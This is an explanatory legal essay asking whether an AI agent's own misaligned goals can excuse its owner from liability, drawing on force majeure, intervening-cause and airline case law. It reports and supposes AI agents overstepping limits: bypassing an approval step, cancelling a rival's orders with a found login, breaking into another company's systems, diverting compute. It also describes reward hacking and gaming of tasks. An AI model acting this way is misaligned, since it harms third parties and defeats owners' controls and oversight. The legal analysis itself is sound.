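# Can an AI System's Own Misaligned Goals Excuse Its Owner from Liability?

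## What does it mean to say that an AI's own goals caused the harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a company database, with little or no human approval of each step. Firms use agents to write code, answer customers and buy supplies. When an agent harms somebody, the injured party will usually sue either the owner or the developer. The owner is the person or firm that put the system to work (statutes usually say "deployer"), and the developer is the company that trained the model or built the system around it. An owner who is sued may argue that nobody asked for the harmful act, and that the agent was pursuing an aim of its own.

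Lawyers can put that answer in three forms. The owner may plead force majeure, an event outside its control that it could neither foresee nor avoid. It may plead an external cause, one that comes from outside the owner and the people and things it is legally responsible for. Or it may plead an intervening cause, a later act or event that contributes to the harm after the owner's own conduct. All three rest on the claim that the system had a misaligned goal, meaning an aim that it in fact pursued and that neither its developer nor its owner intended. By this definition, a system need not be conscious to have a misaligned goal.

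### The purchasing agent

A parts distributor tells its AI purchasing agent to keep stock shortages below 2%. Nobody asks the agent to interfere with other firms' orders, and a written rule forbids it. The agent finds a login in a shared folder and uses it to cancel a rival's orders, and the rival loses $400,000.

Two variants change one fact each. In one, an outsider planted the instruction to cancel the orders. In the other, the developer had published tests showing that the system behaves this way.

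This could happen today. A United Nations panel of 40 scientists and experts reported in July 2026 that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), summarises the views of a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. It describes a milder real case in which an agent had fixed a software bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

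### How a system comes to pursue a goal nobody gave it

Developers shape a modern model's goals through training rather than writing them in directly. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what people want because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains, training has to reduce a rich set of human values to something a computer can calculate, such as a single number or a pass-or-fail check. When behaviour that people don't want earns a high score, training still strengthens it.

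Researchers call this goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, illustrates it with an experiment in which AI systems received feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when an agent carries out a long task, even a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

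A model can also learn the wrong goal from a score that correctly rewards the intended behaviour, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In the standard demonstration, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. Going to the coin and going to that place earned the same reward, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Langosco and colleagues (2022), quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), described this sort of agent as one that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal", where "out-of-distribution" means in situations unlike those of training. That competence matters for the legal argument because an agent that goes efficiently to the wrong place looks much more like somebody acting on purpose than a broken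 machine does.

An owner can contribute to an AI's misaligned goal. The definition of misspecification in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers goals set by users as well as by developers. The distributor presumably wanted a well-stocked warehouse and a lawful business, but it gave the AI a 2% figure as a substitute for those aims. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces an AI's ultimate objectives to a mixture of inputs that no human fully controls or observes: several kinds of training, system prompts (standing instructions), user prompts and accumulated memories. Owners write some of those inputs, so they may contribute a good deal to an aim that nobody intended.

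How far goals go astray in current systems is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that goals misgeneralise to some degree, but objects that many of the examples involve very simple systems, that none comes close to the degree needed for catastrophe, and that any current language model can explain why the mistake is a mistake. This is a fair reply to predictions of disaster, but it matters much less in court, where a loss of $400,000 is enough for a lawsuit. Being able to explain a rule also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. The agent in the Singapore bug-fix story encountered the approval requirement and bypassed it.

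### Five things that "the AI did it" can mean

People use the phrase for at least five different situations, and only one of them is clearly a case of the AI's own goals.

The simplest case is a malfunction, in which the system pursues the task it was given but makes a mistake. Explaining the harm doesn't require any reference to the system's own goals. For example, an AI purchasing agent might misread an order number and cancel a stranger's order. ChatGPT made this kind of error when it invented court decisions for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case that *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) discusses.

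An agent can also cause harm by obeying a bad instruction. If a manager at the distributor had told the agent to cancel the rival's orders, the agent would have done what its owner wanted. Existing legal doctrines can "look through" the agent to the person who gave the order, as IMDA puts it.

A more awkward case is an AI that uses harmful means to pursue a goal it was assigned. Yao takes an example from press reports of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman could not pay it, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent had chosen the means to a goal Heyneman set, which Yao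 describes as the human controlling the "what" and the agent the "how".

An AI pursues a goal of its own when it leaves its assigned task or adds an aim that does not serve that task. Yao calls the wider category "autonomous drift", in which the agent changes its own subgoals or course without checking with the user. A possible example of an AI pursuing its own goal, from IMDA's paper, is an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The same incident can involve both cheating on an assigned task and pursuing a separate goal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026 mainly to cheat on assigned tasks, but some agents dropped their tasks for aims nobody had assigned.

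The last case is hijacking, in which an outsider supplies the agent's goal. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where the agent will read it and the agent follows it as an instruction. The planted-instruction variant of the purchasing example is a case of hijacking. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, compared AI developers and deployers to a knife manufacturer. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the manufacturer will not generally be liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. An AI developer or deployer may have similar protection, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the firm should have prevented the misuse and did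 not. The owner of a hijacked agent can therefore point to a human wrongdoer, unlike the owner of a misaligned one.

It is hard to distinguish a harmful means from a goal of the AI's own, and experts disagree about where the line is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, records one participant who attributed harm to human values imprinted on the model and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another described a system that pursued a subtask from a checklist it had written to reach a human's larger goal, and insisted, "That's still an AI goal."

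The purchasing agent appears to have used a harmful means to its assigned goal, since cancelling the rival's orders leaves more parts for the distributor and so helps meet the 2% shortage target. In a limited sense, the agent did acquire an unintended aim of getting those orders cancelled, but it did so because of the distributor's target. If shortages were already at 1% and the agent kept cancelling orders, the assigned goal would no longer explain its conduct, and the owner could more justifiably say that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own.

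Yao would rather have a court ask at what point the sequence of actions departed from the task the user had authorised than ask what the model "wanted", because research on the insides of neural networks cannot yet provide strong enough evidence of that. His question is easier to answer from a log, but the answer depends heavily on how broadly the owner defined the model's authority. A single incident may also move from one category to another as it unfolds.

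### What the rival would have to prove

The rival would sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, because the two firms have no contract with each other. The most likely claim is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The elements of negligence are much the same across common-law countries.

The rival must show that the distributor owed it a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to find such a duty between strangers when the loss is purely financial, and a good defence lawyer would raise that point well before any argument about the AI's goals. IMDA's working group identified a similar obstacle in its own hypothetical, in which a personal assistant agent hacks a cloud provider to book its user a class. The company behind the agent might not have a close enough relationship with the victims to owe them a duty. For the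 purchasing example, this section assumes that the rival can establish the duty.

The next element is breach, which means conduct below the standard of reasonable care. The rival would point out that the login was in the shared folder and that there was no check before the agent cancelled an order. The distributor would cite its written rule in response.

The defendant's conduct is a factual cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UK statement, thinks this part is seldom mysterious. "In the real world there's a user", he said, according to the Law Gazette, someone who decided to deploy the AI, and in most real examples the use of the AI causes the harm. In negligence, though, the careless part of the owner's conduct must have caused the loss. This requirement can help the owner, as in the cloud-provider hypothetical. The user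 had told the agent to ask before any high-impact action, and the agent's written reasoning showed that it had registered the instruction and set it aside. A better-worded instruction might therefore have changed nothing, in which case a flaw in the wording did not cause the harm. By contrast, the purchasing agent could not have cancelled the orders as it did without the exposed login, so the exposed login was a factual cause of the cancellations.

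Legal cause, or remoteness, limits liability to consequences that the law considers close enough to the breach. The main test is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this kind. Generally, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. The misaligned-goal argument matters most at this step, and this is also where the published-tests variant would hurt the distributor. Finally, the rival must prove damage, in this case the $400,000.

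Strict liability, by contrast, does not require a lack of care, though the claimant still has to prove cause and damage. Legislatures and courts have imposed it for defective products and unusually dangerous activities. In negligence, an owner can point to the AI's misaligned goal to deny breach, arguing that the AI pursued it despite every reasonable precaution, and to deny legal cause. Under strict liability the precautions do not help, so an argument based on the misaligned goal has to defeat causation or establish a recognised defence.

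The claimant must prove the elements of the claim, normally on the balance of probabilities, and the defendant must prove any true defence. The owner must therefore prove force majeure or external cause. An owner who argues intervening cause is, strictly, denying an element that the claimant must prove, but some American courts require the defendant to prove it. An owner who bears the burden of proof needs evidence of where the agent's aim came from, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

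### Why nobody can sue the AI

An AI system is not a legal person. It cannot owe a duty or own money, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay damages. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects. Two ideas would change this, but neither is law. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", run by AIs and owned by humans, that could hold property and answer lawsuits in its own name. Legal Futures reports in *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has discussed legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option.

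Blaming the AI therefore differs from blaming another driver or a subcontractor, who can be brought into the case and made to pay part of the damages. If the owner escapes liability, the developer or the victim bears the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a "responsibility gap" here because the agent lacks personhood, the developer did not foresee the misaligned behaviour, and the user did not intend the crime. That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for crimes that require intent, but it applies poorly to negligence, which depends on whether the owner took reasonable care, not on what it intended.

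Alexander and colleagues explain that when an object causes harm, modern law either traces responsibility to some person, as it does for manufactured goods and owned animals, or treats the event as an "act of god". An owner who blames the AI's goals and has no outsider to accuse is asking a court to treat the actions of the owner's own software much as it would treat a flood.

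## Can an AI's goals count as force majeure or an external cause?

Under the doctrine of force majeure, courts sometimes excuse a defendant because of an event such as a flood. In its classic French form, the doctrine requires the event to be external, unforeseeable and unavoidable. An AI's misaligned goal can be unforeseeable in some cases and, more rarely, unavoidable. But it usually fails the requirement of being external, because the goal is part of a system the owner chose to use.

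Since 2016, article 1218 of the French Civil Code has defined force majeure for contracts. A debtor (the party who owes performance) escapes liability if an event beyond its control prevents it from performing, if it could not reasonably have foreseen the event when it made the contract, and if it could not have avoided the effects through appropriate measures. The parts distributor and its rival have no contract with each other, so a French court could start from article 1242 instead.

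### Defects inside the thing

Under article 1242, people are liable for damage done by things in their keeping, even if they took every care. A keeper can escape liability by proving an external cause, which can be force majeure or an act of a third party or the victim. Such an act generally excuses the keeper completely only if it was unforeseeable and unavoidable.

French law on this question builds on an 1896 decision of the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, about a steam tug whose engine exploded and killed a mechanic named Teffaine. The court held that the explosion was not force majeure because a construction defect had caused it, and that the tug's owner could not escape liability by proving that the builder was at fault or that the defect was hidden. An AI owner would want to make the same two arguments, that the developer created the goal and that nobody could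 see it. In 1930, in the *Jand'heur* case about a girl hit by a lorry, the court confirmed that the keeper of a thing cannot escape liability by proving that he did nothing wrong.

Suppose the distributor is in Lyon. Its lawyers would ask whether the purchasing agent is a "thing". Courts developed the rule for boilers, lorries and other physical objects, and it is unsettled whether it extends to software running on somebody else's servers. The lawyers would also ask whether the distributor was the keeper. Since the *Franck* case of 1941, the keeper has been whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. In that case, a doctor whose car had been stolen was no longer its keeper when the thief killed a postman with it. The owner of a hijacked agent can compare itself to that doctor, but only loosely, because the agent may still be doing the owner's purchasing while it follows the attacker's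 text. If the agent is misaligned rather than hijacked, no outsider has taken control of it, so the owner would have to argue that it lost control to the agent itself.

A better argument comes from a 1956 decision in which the Cour de cassation refused to hold a carrier liable for exploding oxygen cylinders merely because it had possession of them. French lawyers now distinguish keeping a thing's structure, which can stay with the manufacturer, from keeping its behaviour, which passes to the user. Courts have mostly limited this distinction to objects with a dangerous energy of their own, such as bottles and television sets that explode. A trained model could plausibly be added if its owner can neither inspect nor change its workings. But an owner who won on this ground would only show that the developer was the keeper. The goal would still be an internal defect, so the developer couldn't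 call it force majeure either.

Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG) contains a similar rule. The keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable for injuries and property damage that its operation causes, and § 7(2) excuses the keeper only for *höhere Gewalt*, the German equivalent of force majeure. The courts require an event that comes from outside the operation of the vehicle, through natural forces or the acts of other people, so a brake failure doesn't qualify. The event must also be unforeseeable, impossible to prevent at bearable cost even with the utmost care, and rare enough that the operator need not accept it as part of the business.

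When the keepers of several vehicles divide the loss among themselves, § 17(3) offers a more generous defence, the "unavoidable event". A keeper cannot use even this defence if the accident resulted from a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment. A keeper who did everything right may therefore still have to pay if the brakes failed without warning. Germany kept this system when it legalised automated driving functions in 2017. Neither paragraph would cover the rival's purely financial loss, but the reasoning is directly relevant because, under German law, an owner who proves they were careful has not yet proved that the cause was external.

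### Faulty aircraft and absent crews

The most detailed body of law on what counts as internal or external to a business comes from cases about late and cancelled flights. Under EU Regulation 261/2004, airlines owe passengers a fixed sum of between 250 and 600 euros unless they prove that "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption and that reasonable measures could not have avoided it. This defence isn't quite the same as force majeure. A commentary on Mondaq argues that the legislators probably intended something closer to the ordinary doctrine, but that the European Court of Justice has been much stricter in order to protect consumers. The cases are still relevant because the Court has had to decide which failures of complicated machines, and of the people who run them, are internal and which are external.

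The European Court of Justice set the test in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-549/07* (2008), known as *Wallentin-Hermann*. A technical problem excuses an airline from paying compensation for a cancelled flight only if it stems from an event that is not inherent in the normal exercise of the airline's activity and is beyond its actual control. In 2005 Alitalia had cancelled a flight from Vienna to Rome after finding a complex defect in an engine turbine the day before, and it refused to pay the 250 euros that Mrs Wallentin-Hermann claimed. The court held that a problem found during maintenance is not enough by itself, because aircraft are sophisticated machines and inevitably develop faults. Sabotage, terrorism, or a hidden manufacturing defect that the manufacturer or an authority reveals in aircraft already in service could still excuse an airline.

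In *Corina van der Lans contre Koninklijke Luchtvaart Maatschappij NV* (2015), the European Court of Justice refused to excuse KLM from paying a passenger who arrived 29 hours late, although it accepted that the breakdown was unexpected. An engine would not start in Ecuador because two parts, a fuel pump and a hydromechanical unit, had failed together, and KLM had to fly in replacements from Amsterdam. Neither part had exceeded its average lifespan, the manufacturer had given no warning, and an inspection about a month earlier had found nothing. The court reasoned that unexpected faults are an ordinary part of running aircraft and that the airline is responsible for keeping its aircraft working. KLM could not refuse to pay by blaming the manufacturer, but it could sue the manufacturer afterwards.

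Mondaq's commentator thought this was hard on airlines, which are now responsible for events they cannot foresee, and found it counterintuitive to say they control a fault nobody could detect. An AI owner would share this reasonable complaint. The commentator also doubted that the right to sue the manufacturer is worth much in practice, because supply contracts often exclude such claims. AI developers' standard terms often limit their liability too.

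*Krüsemann* is a closer parallel than the fuel pump case because it involved people, who have aims of their own. On 30 September 2016 the German airline TUIfly surprised its staff with a restructuring plan, and they responded by calling in sick, without any union organising it. According to European Sources Online's *Judgment in Case C-195/17* (2018), absence through sickness was normally around 10%, but in the first ten days of October it reached 89% among cockpit crew and 62% among cabin crew. TUIfly cancelled or delayed many flights and argued that this "wildcat strike" was an extraordinary circumstance. The court applied the same two conditions and found that TUIfly met neither. It reasoned that restructuring and the conflicts it provokes are a normal part of business, and that the strike was within TUIfly's control because TUIfly's own decision had set it off and an agreement with staff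 representatives ended it.

TUIfly had not asked its pilots to stay at home, and they did so for their own ends and against the airline's interests, but the court still treated the disruption as internal. The distributor is in a similar position. Its 2% shortage target prompted the agent to cancel the rival's orders, much as the restructuring plan prompted the strike, and the distributor could have changed the target or switched the agent off. The agent's breach of a written rule doesn't help the distributor much either. *Joined cases Krüsemann* (2018) explains that the court declined to distinguish wildcat strikes from lawful ones, because passengers' rights would then depend on each country's labour law. The court later refused to excuse SAS for a strike that a pilots' union had called in full compliance with national law, according to Aviation24.be's *Judgment in Case C-28/20 (Airhelp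 Ltd v Scandinavian Airline System SAS)*.

The same approach covers events that nobody chose. In *Lipton*, a British case under the same rules, BA Cityflyer cancelled a flight because the captain fell ill. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the passengers in 2024. The judges regarded a captain's illness as something an airline should expect to cope with in the ordinary course of business (quoted in *Aeroplane pilot falling ill does not provide defence against compensation rules*, Irish Legal News).

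Airlines are more likely to be excused when the cause lies outside the airline. The European Court of Justice held in *A lightning strike to an aircraft may constitute an extraordinary circumstance* (2025) that a lightning strike can excuse them if it leads to mandatory safety inspections that delay the aircraft. A shortage of baggage loaders can also excuse them when the loaders work for the airport, according to Agence Europe. By analogy, an owner who rents an agent from a developer and runs it on the developer's servers could argue that the agent is more like the airport's loaders than the airline's pilots. But an airline doesn't direct the airport's loaders, whereas the distributor gave the agent its target and access to the distributor's systems.

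All these rulings interpret the 2004 regulation. The European Parliament (2026) approved a revision of air passenger rights in July, but the court's distinction between a business and its surroundings is useful however the rules on flights change. Parliament made a similar distinction for AI in 2020, when it proposed that operators of high-risk systems could plead force majeure but could not plead that the system had acted autonomously.

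### Foreseeing the goal

Whether a misaligned goal was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that the purchasing agent would find that particular login and cancel those particular orders, but many people have predicted that an agent with a numerical target may break a rule to reach it. The United Nations panel's warning that there are "no scientific guarantees" against agents violating their instructions also makes it hard for an owner to argue that this kind of behavior was unforeseeable.

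The same question of how broadly to describe what happened arises in negligence. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the causal pathway was novel or complex. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce prefers a broader description. According to Pinsent Masons, it considers developers and deployers highly likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". An owner who pleads force majeure has a harder task than a defendant in negligence, because the owner bears the burden of proof.

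The evidence that supports this defence can also undermine it. To show that a misaligned goal caused the harm, the owner would want to produce the developer's test results and reports of other customers' agents doing the same thing. If those documents existed before the harm, they tend to prove that the owner should have expected it. In the published-tests variant, the distributor can explain the incident very well but can hardly call it a surprise. The defence works best when the evidence emerges after the harm.

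Timing also matters in contract cases, because Article 1218 covers only events that a party could not reasonably have foreseen when it made the contract. A distributor that signed a ten-year supply agreement in 2019 could truthfully say it had never imagined an AI agent interfering with its deliveries. But if it installed the agent in 2026, when the risks were widely known, a court is unlikely to regard the interference as beyond its control.

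### Preventing the act

An owner usually cannot find a misaligned goal by looking inside a model, but the harm may still be avoidable, because preventing an act is often much easier than detecting the aim behind it. The distributor could have kept the login out of the shared folder or required an employee to approve every cancellation. Either measure might have stopped the agent, whatever its goal.

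For this part of the defence, the court in *Wallentin-Hermann* required an airline to show that it could not have prevented the cancellation even by using all its staff, equipment and money, short of "intolerable sacrifices" in light of its capacities. Meeting the minimum maintenance rules does not prove that the airline took all reasonable measures. By the same reasoning, owners could not rely on having completed a regulator's checklist or followed the developer's setup guide if they could have afforded an obvious further precaution.

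Some agents may defeat precautions that would normally be adequate. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got past the security of an AI company, and a parts distributor cannot be expected to do better. If the purchasing agent had broken through a well-designed barrier instead of finding an exposed login, the owner would have quite a strong claim that it could not have avoided the harm. But the goal would still have come from inside the owner's system, and such break-ins become easier to foresee as more of them are publicised.

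### Writing AI misbehaviour into a contract

Parties to a contract can choose their own rules. Suppose the distributor's agent also cancels a delivery of brake discs that the distributor owes to a chain of garages. The garages would sue for breach of contract, and the distributor would look for a force majeure clause.

A typical force majeure clause lists events such as war, fire and strikes, then adds any other event beyond a party's reasonable control. English law has no general doctrine of force majeure, so the outcome depends on the clause's wording, and the party relying on the clause must prove that its case falls within it. New York's highest court read such a clause narrowly in *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), where the tenant of a roller-skating rink could no longer obtain the insurance its lease required. The court said that a clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically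 includes the event that prevented performance. Few contracts mention an AI system with its own aims, so the distributor would have to rely on the general words about control. The garages would reply that the distributor gave the agent its permissions and could have withdrawn them.

International sales of goods often fall under a United Nations convention, the CISG. Article 79 excuses a party that proves its failure to perform was due to an "impediment beyond his control". The party must also show that it could not reasonably have been expected to take the impediment into account when it made the contract, or to avoid or overcome it. The excuse protects the party only from damages, so the other side can still use other remedies, such as ending the contract if the breach is serious enough.

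In 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied article 79 to a case about wax that was meant to protect grapevines but damaged them. The seller had not made the wax and blamed its supplier. The court held that the seller carried the risk of its supplier's failures and could escape liability only if the cause lay outside the control of both. This reasoning weakens the case of an owner who blames the developer, because a goal that arose during training came from a process the developer designed and ran, even if the developer never intended the outcome.

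Where a contract has no suitable clause, English law offers only frustration. This doctrine ends a contract when a later event makes performance impossible, or radically different from what the parties agreed. A party cannot rely on it if its own choice brought the event about, which lawyers call self-induced frustration. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a firm had chartered a trawler that needed a licence to fish with its type of net. The firm obtained three licences, allocated them to other trawlers and then claimed that it could not lawfully use the chartered one. The judges held that this was the firm's own choice. In *The Super Servant Two* (1990), a company planned to carry a drilling rig on one of two vessels, but the one it picked sank and the other was committed to different contracts. The Court of Appeal held that the contract was not frustrated, because the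 company's allocation of its vessels had helped make performance impossible. A distributor that entrusted its deliveries to an AI agent when employees could have handled them would face a similar objection.

However, the contract in *The Super Servant Two* also contained a force majeure clause that could cover the loss of the vessel. The court held that the company could rely on it, provided that its negligence had not caused the sinking. A clause can therefore excuse a party when the general law would not, and two businesses could in principle write one about AI. They might agree to extend deadlines when an agent acts against written instructions despite specified controls. To avoid arguing about what the agent "wanted", they could also require the developer to confirm that the same fault has appeared in other customers' systems.

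Such a clause would make the garages bear a risk that the distributor is better placed to manage, so they would probably want a lower price, or the opposite clause, stating that a party's AI systems are always within its control. The law also limits clauses that excuse non-performance. In England, a business that relies on such a clause in its own standard terms may have to show that the clause is reasonable. In France, article 1170 strikes out a clause that deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance, which could include a clause that lets a supplier off delivering whenever its software decides not to.

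In any case, the clause would bind only the parties to it. The rival never agreed to bear the risk of the distributor's agent, so the clause would not affect its $400,000 claim. Likewise, the contract between the distributor and the developer can decide which of them finally bears the loss, but it cannot take away the rival's right to sue.

### Autonomous weapons

States also have a force majeure defence, and Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, examines whether they could use it when an autonomous weapon attacks civilians. Under article 23 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the defence requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible for the state to meet its obligation. A state cannot use the defence if the situation is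 due to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if it had assumed the risk. Albader notes that a state that merely contributed to the situation in good faith may still be able to use it.

Albader thinks the force majeure defence should fail in almost every case. Malfunctions are foreseeable because they have happened before, as in 2007, when a semi-autonomous weapon malfunctioned and killed several South African soldiers. They are also not beyond the control of a state that chose to deploy the weapon. Albader accepts that a state might find it materially impossible to regain control of a weapon that had been hijacked or had broken down beyond repair, and that this might not be due to the state's own conduct. But the defence would still fail because the state assumed the risk. Even a state that took every precaution knew there was a danger to guard against, and it deployed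 the weapon anyway. Albader also argues that force majeure can never excuse a breach of the basic principles of humanitarian law, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

Albader's argument about risk is the most useful part for private owners and the easiest to overstate. Albader supports it with the 1972 convention that makes a state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. But states accepted that liability by treaty, which doesn't show that a state accepts every risk of a weapon by using it. Some of the reasoning is openly about what the law should be. For instance, because it is hard to find out whether a state knew its weapon was unpredictable, Albader concludes that no state should be able to plead unforeseeability.

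Albader also argues that even a hacked weapon's attack was avoidable, since the state could have left the weapon unused. By that reasoning, a shipowner could never use a storm as a defence, because the ship could have stayed in port. It is sounder to argue only that an owner who deploys an agent knowing its behaviour is unpredictable cannot later treat ordinary unpredictability as an outside event. This argument is strongest for weapons, because civilians have no say in their use and can be killed by them. It also applies to the distributor, because a business rival has no say in its choice of software.

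### A defect that nobody could find

The defence is strongest when nobody was at fault. Suppose nobody chose the AI's goal, the developer ran every known test and found nothing, and the owner took sensible precautions but could neither inspect nor retrain the model. Suppose also that thousands of other firms were running the same model with the same hidden flaw. The owner could then argue that the flaw did not belong to its business.

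Two judgments from June 2024 are legally relevant to that question. In the first, a fuel gauge failed on a five-month-old Finnair aircraft shortly before take-off, and the passengers arrived about 20 hours late. The aircraft was the first to show the problem, but every aircraft of the type was later found to have the same design defect. According to FlightGlobal, neither the manufacturer nor the safety authorities had known about it. The European Court of Justice held that such a defect could be an extraordinary circumstance. The law firm HFW explains that an airline does not control a latent design defect because it has no power to identify or remedy it. Ganado Advocates, in *Navigating extraordinary circumstances*, note that the court distinguished events that originate inside the airline from those that originate outside it, and treated the manufacturer's design error as external.

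The other case concerned an engine whose manufacturer had warned the airline about a hidden design defect some months before it caused a delay. *Hidden plane defects and cancelled flights* (2024) reports that the warning did not defeat the defence, since the court found that the airline still "had no means of control to correct it". The warning was relevant instead to whether the airline had taken all reasonable measures, which might have included keeping a back-up aircraft and crew on standby. The court did not expect the airline to shrink its operations in case a hypothetical defect appeared. This is a better answer than Albader's to the suggestion that an owner could have done without the technology. The ruling would also help the distributor in the published-tests variant, since the tests would raise the standard of precaution without automatically making the defect internal.

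An owner would still have trouble bringing a misaligned goal within these rulings. *Is the pro-consumer trend of the European Court of Justice in aviation* (Clyde & Co, 2024) quotes the Finnair exception, which covers an unexpected and unprecedented failure in a new aircraft model, where the manufacturer recognises a hidden design defect that affects every aircraft of the type. An AI developer would be reluctant to admit such a defect, because doing so could invite claims for a defective product. The defect also may not be common to every copy of the model. An agent's aims depend partly on its instructions, permissions and accumulated memories, and other firms using the same model may never have given it a 2% target or access to a shared folder containing someone's login.

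The bigger difference is in what the defence excuses. Finnair discovered a fault and kept the aircraft on the ground, so the passengers were late but safe. The court excused the airline from paying them a fixed sum for the delay. It did not decide that a hidden design defect would excuse an airline whose aircraft injured somebody. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on board an international flight, up to a fixed limit, even if it proves that it was not negligent. The tug owner in 1896 was liable for the mechanic's death even though somebody else had created the hidden defect in the engine. Nobody chose that defect, just as nobody chose the AI's goal. This shows that nobody is to blame, but not that the cause was external.

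Finnair's position therefore helps an owner who stops an agent more than one whose agent has already done harm. Suppose the developer discovers the misaligned goal and tells every customer to switch the system off immediately. The distributor does so, has no affordable substitute, and delivers to the garages a week late. If its contract contained a suitable clause, it could argue with some force that an outside event had prevented it from performing. The rival whose orders the agent cancelled before the warning would still have its claim.

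## Does the AI's own decision break the chain of causation?

Lawyers describe the events leading from a defendant's carelessness to a claimant's loss as a chain. An intervening cause is a later link in that chain. Most intervening causes leave the defendant liable, but some end that liability. American lawyers call these superseding causes. English lawyers call such a cause a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act) and say that it breaks the chain.

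This argument would appeal to the parts distributor because the distributor could admit some carelessness and still use it. Perhaps it should not have left a login in a shared folder, but the login did no harm until the purchasing agent used it to cancel the rival's orders. The distributor would say that the agent's misaligned goal was a new cause, and that the distributor's own carelessness no longer counts.

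Courts have long considered how free an intervening act was. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two men in turn picked it up and threw it away from themselves. It then exploded in Scott's face, and he lost an eye. The court held Shepherd liable. One judge reasoned that the two men had not acted as free agents, because they were only protecting themselves.

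### A free, deliberate and informed act

In the best-known modern account, *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed human act breaks the chain if the person intends the harm. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette and sets fire to some bracken. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames into a forest, he caused the forest fire, but if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), when it quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, because the other man, an informed adult, had chosen to inject it.

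An AI agent's choice can fit much of this description. It is often deliberate, in the sense that the agent writes a plan, compares ways of carrying it out and picks one. It can also be informed, since the agent's instructions may have included the distributor's written rule against interfering with other firms' orders. Hart and Honoré used "free" to mean roughly that the person was not acting under pressure, by mistake or with impaired judgement, and nobody was threatening the purchasing agent when it cancelled the orders.

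However, the defendants had shaped the process that produced the choice. *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a House of Lords case, offers a human parallel. A machine at a car factory had nearly killed Thomas Corr, who became severely depressed and took his own life almost six years later. His employer argued that the suicide broke the chain. The judges disagreed because the employer's negligence had caused the depression that impaired his judgement. By analogy, a developer whose training produced a misaligned goal can hardly present the resulting act as independent of its work. The same reasoning applies to an owner, but only so far as the owner's targets, prompts and permissions contributed to the goal.

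Hart and Honoré also wrote about human beings, and limiting their rule to humans makes practical sense, because a victim can sue a stranger who pours petrol on a fire but cannot sue an AI agent. According to Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepted that an AI's autonomous acts are close in substance to human decisions, but noted that it is not always clear who could be legally responsible for them.

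The Taskforce prefers to compare AI to a child. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that a child's limited autonomy usually does not break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately and voluntarily. In *Dixon v Bell* (1816), for example, a man sent a young servant girl to fetch a loaded gun. She pointed it at a boy in play, pulled the trigger and injured him, and the man was liable.

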